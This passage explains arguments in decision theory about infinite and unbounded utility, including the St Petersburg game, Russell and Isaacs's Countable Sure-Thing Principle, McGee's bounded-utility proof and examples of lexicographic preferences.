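*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how this disappointment can cost an agent money. Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and add $100. The ride there costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap, as she would have after any other result, and goes home $50 poorer.

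Foreseeing this doesn't help Lin. If she knew the stranger was coming to tell her how her *own* ticket had turned out and then offer a slightly worse swap, she would pay to avoid the meeting, even though she could hear the news and keep her ticket for free. A logarithmic agent has the same problems with tickets for Menger's game.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of separate cases, and one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall. If it is also better in some case, it must be better overall. For finite lists, this is essentially Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a foundation of standard decision theory. The usual arguments for Savage's version are that people who violate it choose strategies sure to do worse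 than available alternatives, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that the same arguments support the infinite version.

They also argue that more exotic numbers won't rescue Lin. The hyperreal numbers used in *Evaluating the Infinite* give the St Petersburg game an infinite value. But the game always pays a finite prize, so any outcome certain to be worth that infinite value would be better than the game. So no outcome, even an infinitely good one, could be exactly as good as playing the game.

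*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) supports bounded utility with a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. A series of bets on coin tosses can illustrate it. On the first toss, the agent loses 1 unit of utility if the coin lands heads and wins 3 if it lands tails. After one tail, it loses 4 on heads and wins 8 on tails. After two, it loses 12 or wins 20, and so on. Calculated before the first toss, each bet adds 1 to the agent's expected utility. But when the first heads comes, the agent loses 1 unit more than it has won so far. A logarithmic agent that accepts the whole series is therefore certain to lose 1 unit of utility, which is 63% of its wealth.

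The post concedes that nobody has time for infinitely many bets. If the bets stop after a finite number, the agent keeps a small chance of a win large enough to justify the risk. One reader compares the proof to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, whose sum seems to depend on how we group the terms. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum rather than conclude that there must be a largest integer. Similarly, *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games.

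The post's author relies at least as much on introspection. When he imagines better and better worlds, they seem to approach an optimum instead of improving forever. A reader replied that this may only reflect how people get used to good things. Russell and Isaacs also distrust intuitions about huge stakes, and cite an experiment in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. This distrust weakens the argument for a cap because paying a mugger seems foolish, but it equally weakens the objection that a capped planner neglects 9 × 10^32 lives.

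More abstract principles don't settle the matter either. Russell finds that the general principles behind two leading arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, but restricted versions of them support it.

Russell and Isaacs's argument counts against utility that rises without limit, and against utility that falls without limit as positive outcomes shrink, but it doesn't rule out infinite differences in value. In one of their examples, Maggie thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home. She always takes the higher chance of the aquarium, considers the park only when the chances of the aquarium are equal, and never breaks the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. An agent who first minimised the chance of a zero outcome, and then ranked the remaining outcomes with a bounded utility function, would have preferences of the same kind.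 The plain logarithmic rule breaks even Savage's original principle, because it treats options with a chance of a zero outcome as tied.
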